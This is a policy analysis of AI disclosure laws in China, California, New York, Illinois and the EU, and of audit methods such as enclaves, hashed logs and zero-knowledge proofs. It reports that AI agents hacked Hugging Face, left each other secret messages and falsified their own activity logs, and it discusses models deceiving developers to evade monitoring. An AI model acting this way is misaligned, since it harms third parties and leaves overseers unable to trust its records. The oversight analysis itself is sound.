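Chinese developers also have to disclose information to a regulator, which weakens the argument that telling a regulator about training data would make a company lose the race. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment before launch, and must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

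Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works, and to give officials the technical help and data they need. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. This is a much broader power to demand training information than any US federal agency has over AI developers in general.

The public sees far less. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025, but its published lists give little more than the service and provider names and the filing details. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, most within four hours, under rules in force since November 2025.

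Chinese regulators use these powers largely to control content. The technical standard for the security assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. A model could pass this test and still be very good at hacking. The Interim Measures also do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so they would not have applied to the kind of model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

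Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under these rules, which suggests that a company can disclose information confidentially to a government without ruining its competitive position. This is weaker evidence for American companies, because they have more secrets to lose and may trust their government less. A Chinese company's filing also does not reassure foreigners, who cannot read it or independently confirm what it contains.

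## What disclosure laws require and what they let companies withhold

No US federal law gives a regulator the general power over AI developers that China's internet regulator has. The main American disclosure duties come from three state laws on catastrophic risk: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies and gives its regulator much stronger powers than the state laws do.

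### Four laws compared

The state laws share most of their wording. Each applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The table below is based on the text of the statutes, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The last column combines the EU's AI Act with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has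 to show compliance another way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk |
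| What goes only to the regulator | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | Technical documentation on request; incident reports; under the code, the full framework and model reports |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The same | The same | From public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
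| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit | Under the code, outside evaluators must test the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
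| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

All three states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the maximum EU fine would be about $2 billion if Anthropic earned as much in every quarter. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports on new models and report incidents, but the main penalties in the state laws apply only to large developers.

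### How SB 53's redaction rule works

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 if it follows three steps:

1. It must have a permitted reason. The redaction has to be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason.
2. It must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
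3. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same words as California's SB 53. No official in any of the three states checks redactions before publication, and SB 53 does not require the developer to send the state the full text. California's attorney general can sue a developer for publishing a document that does not comply, and the five-year rule should preserve the evidence. But the attorney general would first need a reason to doubt the redacted passage, which only the company has read.

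Developers can also withhold much of their risk assessments without redacting anything, because the law requires them to publish only summaries. Suppose a developer publishes a three-page summary of a 200-page assessment. If it blacks out a paragraph of the summary, it must explain why and keep the original text. But it does not have to explain what it left out of the summary, and the redaction rule does not require it to keep the rest of the assessment. A company can therefore avoid questions about redactions by writing a shorter summary.

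SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That should deter outright lies. It probably does less to prevent vague but accurate statements, such as Anthropic's remark that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, when its private estimate was just under a twofold speedup.

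### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU relies less on publication and more on a regulator that can read confidential material. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its powers build on each other:

1. **Documents.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.
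2. **Testing.** If the documents are insufficient, or if the AI Office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

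Article 78 governs how officials and their experts handle this material. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except where the EU's trade secrets directive allows disclosure, such as to reveal misconduct in the general public interest. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must secure it properly and delete it when they no longer need it.

A developer cannot refuse a valid request just because the answer contains a trade secret, though it can argue that the request goes further than necessary. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

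Companies that sign the code's safety chapter go further by promising to give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, normally by the time of release. They may redact these documents only if national security law requires it. The AI Office can therefore read safety documents from a San Francisco company that California officials have no right to see under SB 53.

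The public gets much less, because the Act itself requires these developers to publish only a summary of their training data. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected. This is more specific than the broad categories in OpenAI's California summary, but readers can learn little from it about whether a model is dangerous.

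Article 78 also allows the EU to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest that the United States use this provision, through which American officials could get information about American models from the EU.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits are due in 2028.

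The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a firm like Accenture, which sells services based on the models of the company it evaluates.

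The audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. It does not evaluate the quality of the framework, so a developer could set weak safety thresholds, follow them, and pass. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and an audit limited to compliance seems especially vulnerable to that.

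State officials may see no more of the audit than the public does. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send the same version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, confirms that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. However, the law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

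Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors share full reports with regulators in some cases and publish redacted versions. Illinois could have done this with little risk to trade secrets, because it had already created the public records exemption.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

New York replaced the text of the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The law firm considers the core transparency requirements largely intact.

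New York's amended law dropped two important rules from the version that the legislature passed in 2025. One required large developers to show officials their safety protocols on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The other forbade the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's officials may be able to recover some of that access. The amended law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, explicitly including ones on sending frameworks to the office and providing more information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power to ask for more information. New York also requires large developers to register with the new office and pay its costs, so the office should at least know which developers it regulates.

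The EU amended its AI Act too. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the AI Office's power to fine their developers began on schedule in August 2026.

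### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
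3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law narrowly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour "outside of an evaluation". The law's first three categories clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. But their summary makes the fourth category, which covers models deceiving their developer, sound narrower than it is. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

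Arnold and Llerena examine the fourth category in more detail. They think the models arguably used deceptive techniques and the exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. Better hacking skills make future harm more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident was far from causing mass injury or $1 billion of damage.

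Their commentary appeared in July. In August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which considerably strengthens the case for deception. The case for catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, because SB 53's definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control only if they could materially contribute to harm on a very large scale.

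California officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke more than two weeks before METR and OpenAI published their reports. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. The investigation may produce more information than a mandatory report would have.

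Even if the incident had been reportable, the report could have been very short. SB 53 requires it to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day, so it would have met California's 15-day deadline.

The takeover of a German wiki in May is a clearer example of the gap. The public learned of it only through Reuters, and Mission Local points out that SB 53 did not cover it either. Under a broader reporting rule, the state could have learned of a dangerous pattern before the attack on Hugging Face.

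The other two state laws would not have helped, because neither was in force. Their shorter deadlines would have made no difference anyway, since both laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The definition also leaves out some very serious events. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states. Anthropic, as a listed company, would have to tell investors about a material breach within four business days of deciding it was material, but that rule does not apply to private companies such as OpenAI.

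The EU's code of practice comes closest to covering the Hugging Face incident. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to file its first report by 25 July. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and would give officials much more detail than California's short statement.

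OpenAI might have argued that the Act did not apply, because most of the agents ran on an internal model it had never put on the European market. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakens that argument. Any report to the AI Office would be confidential, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered the incident. That bill applied to a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and did not require deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection. The bill's annual outside audits might have made more difference, because an auditor could have noticed how OpenAI handled earlier warnings.

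OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Legislators would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident themselves.

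Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of unexpected events, signs of dangerous capability and security failures, even if no one has been harmed. They argue that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether an event shows greater risk. A broader rule would produce more false alarms. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by letting companies send a brief notice first and allowing more time for less urgent incidents.

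They also want officials to share what they learn. California's law expressly allows state officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but does not mention the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. New York's law allows officials to share both. Those summaries may contain the earliest warning of a dangerous model, and federal agencies are better able than a state emergency office to act on it.

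### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would depend on a developer's size. They include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

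The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. The bill grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national rule would save developers from preparing similar documents for several states. Outsiders would gain from replacing state rules only if the federal regulator received more information than the states do now, such as unredacted audit reports.

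LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state decides the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included equivalent audits.

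### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic has also tried to shape federal law. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under its terms, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

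It is reasonable to argue for involving a court, because a judge could stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons or to help a competitor, and developers have recently complained about unexplained federal restrictions on their models. But the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe with evidence that mostly belongs to the company, and officials who receive only summaries and redacted reports could rarely do that. A high standard of proof would be easier to defend if the bill also gave officials full access to test results and internal records.

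Anthropic's draft does not affect any state law unless Congress enacts it.

### Whether disclosure laws produce only paperwork

Critics of disclosure laws often object that companies will publish long documents and change nothing, and SB 53 makes this fairly easy. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they choose their own thresholds and safeguards. They can also meet the requirement to report on each model with the system cards that most of them already published.

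In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the voluntary policy's promises to pause. Even when a developer weakens the framework that the law requires, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

But publication also makes a company's promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. The first public test came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that its safety report on the model had clarified it, according to Fortune (2026).

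A small group with no inside access could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both documents. Without SB 53, the group could have complained about a broken promise but not about a violation of law. But only the attorney general can enforce that part of the law, and that office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If officials do nothing, outsiders will not find out whether OpenAI's interpretation was correct, and other developers will learn that vague wording is useful.

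There is even less evidence about what companies send to the state in private. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot check them. A developer must summarise "any assessment" it makes of that risk, and Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule can encourage a company to assess less. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring the company's framework to describe how it assesses the risk.

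The evidence so far partly supports the complaint about paperwork, but mainly as a criticism of weak standards and limited access. An EU official who can read an unredacted report and then test the model is much better able to check whether the report is true. The AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, so it is too early to judge how well it will use that access.

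From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. If the first report lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none met the definition or companies failed to report them.

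## Ways to check claims without publishing secrets

Most of these laws concern what a company must publish. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues started instead from what an outside expert would need to see in private. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. The public gets the auditor's conclusions but not most of the material behind them.

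### Four levels of assurance

Readers can judge an auditor's conclusion only if they know how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
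| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
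| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few closest to the state of the art. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The six METR employees who have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 probably have access closer to AAL-2. Cost should not stop a large developer, since $1 million is no more than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

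The top two levels are much harder because auditors would have to establish that nobody had left anything out. An employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safeguard by changing one setting. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power. They would also have to keep checking, because findings can go out of date within days. The records they would need are often the ones the company most needs to protect, a problem familiar from arms control.

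Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Those dates now look optimistic. Secure enclaves, one of the tools they hoped to scale up, have been tested with a real company's model, but only on a single chip.

### Reading rooms and split teams

The simplest tool is a reading room, where auditors can read confidential documents in full on the company's premises or computers but cannot take copies away. This keeps the documents from competitors and the public, and from hackers who break into the auditor's own systems. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine sensitive information about each other.

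A reading room fails if the company chooses what goes into it, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face inquiry. Auditors can guard against this by asking for a complete register of documents and drawing their own random sample from it. They also need some privacy, because a company that sees which files they open can guess what they suspect.

Auditors will still remember what they read. A company can limit the damage from a leak by splitting the audit, so that one specialist sees the training data, another sees the security records, and a lead auditor combines their conclusions. Each specialist signs a strict nondisclosure agreement and may have to wait before joining a competitor.

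A split team can miss dangers that become visible only when one person knows several facts. OpenAI's own teams had this problem before the Hugging Face breach. NDAs also deter AI auditors less than they might, because these auditors have no licence comparable to the one an accountant can lose for leaking a client's secrets.

### AI summaries

A company could instead let an AI model read material that is too sensitive to show any outsider. An auditor might ask the AI whether any training run had penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. The AI could answer "yes, in two of 40 runs" without revealing how the company trains its models.

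*Auditor in a box*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would put an AI auditor in a sealed computer whose software both sides have agreed on. A commenter pointed out that a rigged auditor could still leak a little information. For example, it could raise a false alarm only if the company used a certain training technique, so the alarm would reveal that the company used it. The commenter suggested using five models from five different firms and releasing only what at least three of them agreed on.

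The same commenter worried that a company could tamper with the records before submitting them. Even accurate records don't guarantee a good summary. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's bias towards OpenAI's agents because its researchers could read the transcripts. An auditor who saw only the summaries would have been much less likely to notice the bias, so this tool seems better for finding leads than for clearing a company of suspicion.

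### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. When the enclave starts, it signs a fingerprint of its software with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who plans to send it data can first check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.

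Enclaves can protect both sides of an evaluation. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions out of the developer's training data.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of this method in August. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, believe it was the first to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's private test. The evaluator was AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute where Brundage works. The trial went roughly as follows:

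1. The partners started an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud and checked its fingerprint.
2. Google sent in the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models.
3. AVERI sent in questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium.
4. The model answered inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the answers and graded them.

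Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software used in the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the evaluators' questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

Encryption slows the chip by less than 5%, and human work takes up far more of the time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI that used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of data as stand-ins for real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026. Development costs are also substantial. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure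 Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million for this work.

The Gemini trial required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but in this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could not fully rule out that it would copy the questions out of the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this, which was reasonable for a friendly trial, but an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would need stronger guarantees.

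Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to them. In October 2025, academic researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a computer's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. A data centre's owner has the physical access to do the same, so in a hostile audit the machine should be somewhere that neither side controls alone.

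The trial also gave AVERI only the model's answers, which are unreliable evidence of hidden behaviour. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let evaluators measure a model's internal activity while limiting how much information could leave it. Larger models would need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

### A published hash of test logs

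A company can also prove that a document has not changed while keeping it from the public. It does this with a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Under a common method called SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a company finishes testing a model on 1 March, puts 1,000 test logs into one archive and publishes the archive's hash. In September an auditor visits, recalculates the hash and gets the same result, so the auditor knows the logs haven't changed since 1 March. If someone had rewritten one embarrassing answer in June, the hashes would differ.

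The matching hash does not show that the logs are complete or accurate. The company may have run the tests five times and archived only the best run. An employee could have edited the logs in February or tested a safer model than the one on sale. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI had hashed those logs immediately afterwards, a later check would have shown only that the logs, including the false entries, had not changed since then.

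The company can make deleted logs harder to hide by including in each log the hash of the previous one. If someone removes the third log, the hash in the fourth will no longer match the log before it. An employee could still run a test without logging it, so the auditor would also want to compare the logs with records of computing use. The auditor can check whether the results are true by repeating some of the tests on the model that customers use.

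A hash alone doesn't hide a secret that has few possible values. If the company published the hash of a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the score before hashing it, and showing the auditor the random number later.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who has only a hash still has to see the logs. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A company could use one to prove a model's test score while keeping the weights secret.

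In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for language models. The company first commits to a particular set of weights by sending the auditor a kind of fingerprint of them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after receiving it, so the company cannot adjust the model to suit them. The company then returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

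Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in less than half a second. These times cover the models' main operations, not a complete audit, and the largest frontier models are far bigger.

Proving that a model wrote a particular text takes a long time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system that needs 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a transcript of one million tokens would take almost five years on one such system. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were several times longer than that.

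Liang and colleagues' method also reveals information that a frontier developer and its evaluator might want to hide. The auditor must know the model's architecture, and the company sees the test questions. An enclave can keep the questions secret, so it suits a private benchmark better.

A proof of the score does not show how the company trained the model. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that could prove the training itself but needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image model. A million steps at that speed would take more than 28 years. *Zero knowledge verification* (2026) argues that a practical method for frontier training must add less than 10% to the cost. For now, zero-knowledge proofs can support narrow claims about fairly small models, but they cannot replace an auditor's visit to a frontier developer.

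### Financial audit and nuclear inspection

In other industries, outsiders can examine company secrets under legal powers that most AI evaluators lack. A company that sells shares to the American public must file accounts that a registered auditor has checked. The auditor sees contracts, bank records and other confidential material, and publishes an opinion. Executives who deliberately mislead the auditor break federal law.

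Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year, and it can demand firms' working papers and fine or bar the firms. The law keeps those papers confidential. The board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

These powers work because companies want access to American investors. For years, China was determined to protect its secrets and prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting Chinese audit firms. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. In response, China let the inspectors in in 2022.

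Nuclear inspectors have a problem closer to that of AI auditors, because some of what they see could help someone build a weapon. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many have also signed an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice.

Under the protocol, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect sensitive designs or commercial secrets. It might cover equipment while inspectors take measurements or swab nearby surfaces for traces of uranium. But these restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from credibly establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

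AI evaluators have no comparable power and cannot ask anyone to punish a refusal, except for Illinois's future auditors and the experts whom the EU's AI Office can appoint. The FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois's law by having licensed organisations assess whether a very large developer's safety framework and risk controls are adequate, not just whether the developer follows them (bill text in Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

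AI law could usefully borrow the IAEA's rule on managed access, which would let a developer hide a detail from an auditor only if the auditor had another way to reach a conclusion. Legal power alone would not be enough, because AI auditors, unlike nuclear inspectors measuring uranium, do not yet agree on how to measure many of the risks they look for.

### Safe harbours for independent researchers

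Many researchers have no contract with a developer and test its public products. If they break the terms of use, the company may suspend their accounts or sue them, even if they were looking for a danger to the public. A legal safe harbour would protect people who do this research in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues want the protection to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would qualify only if they followed published rules for testing, disclosed their findings responsibly, did not take or misuse sensitive information, and broke no other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show they had met these conditions.

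Professional auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. A small audit firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an honest report that lowered the developer's share price. But if the law protected both developers and auditors too broadly, someone harmed by a model might be unable to sue either.

American law offers only part of this protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for researchers who test AI models for bias and other harms. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the copyright rule.

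Developers could remove many of those obstacles without waiting for legislation. They could publicly allow outsiders to test their models, name a contact for reports and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies do for people who find security flaws. This would help outsiders find dangers in public products but would not let them see a company's internal records.

### Full reports for regulators and summaries for the public

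An audit can also produce different reports for different readers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

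Similarly, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration receives detailed trial data and publishes its reviews of approved drugs with trade secrets removed. Illinois's audit law does not separate what the regulator sees from what the public sees in this way.

METR's redaction statements already serve some of the same purpose as the auditor's statement, but Brundage and colleagues would also send disputes about redactions to arbitration. They also want the auditor to report when a company denied access, and to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company had no good reason, much as an accountant who cannot get enough evidence declines to give a clean opinion.

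The public still has to trust the regulator to act on the full report, which is a lot to ask when CAISI, the US testing centre, publishes none of its research. A good summary should therefore give outsiders enough detail to question officials if they don't act.

### Whether audits create false assurance

An audit that misses a serious problem may be worse than no audit, because people who would have been cautious rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. It cites a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. When researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, they found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because employers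 can largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

More established verification systems have failed too. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and found it in order. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to that failure.

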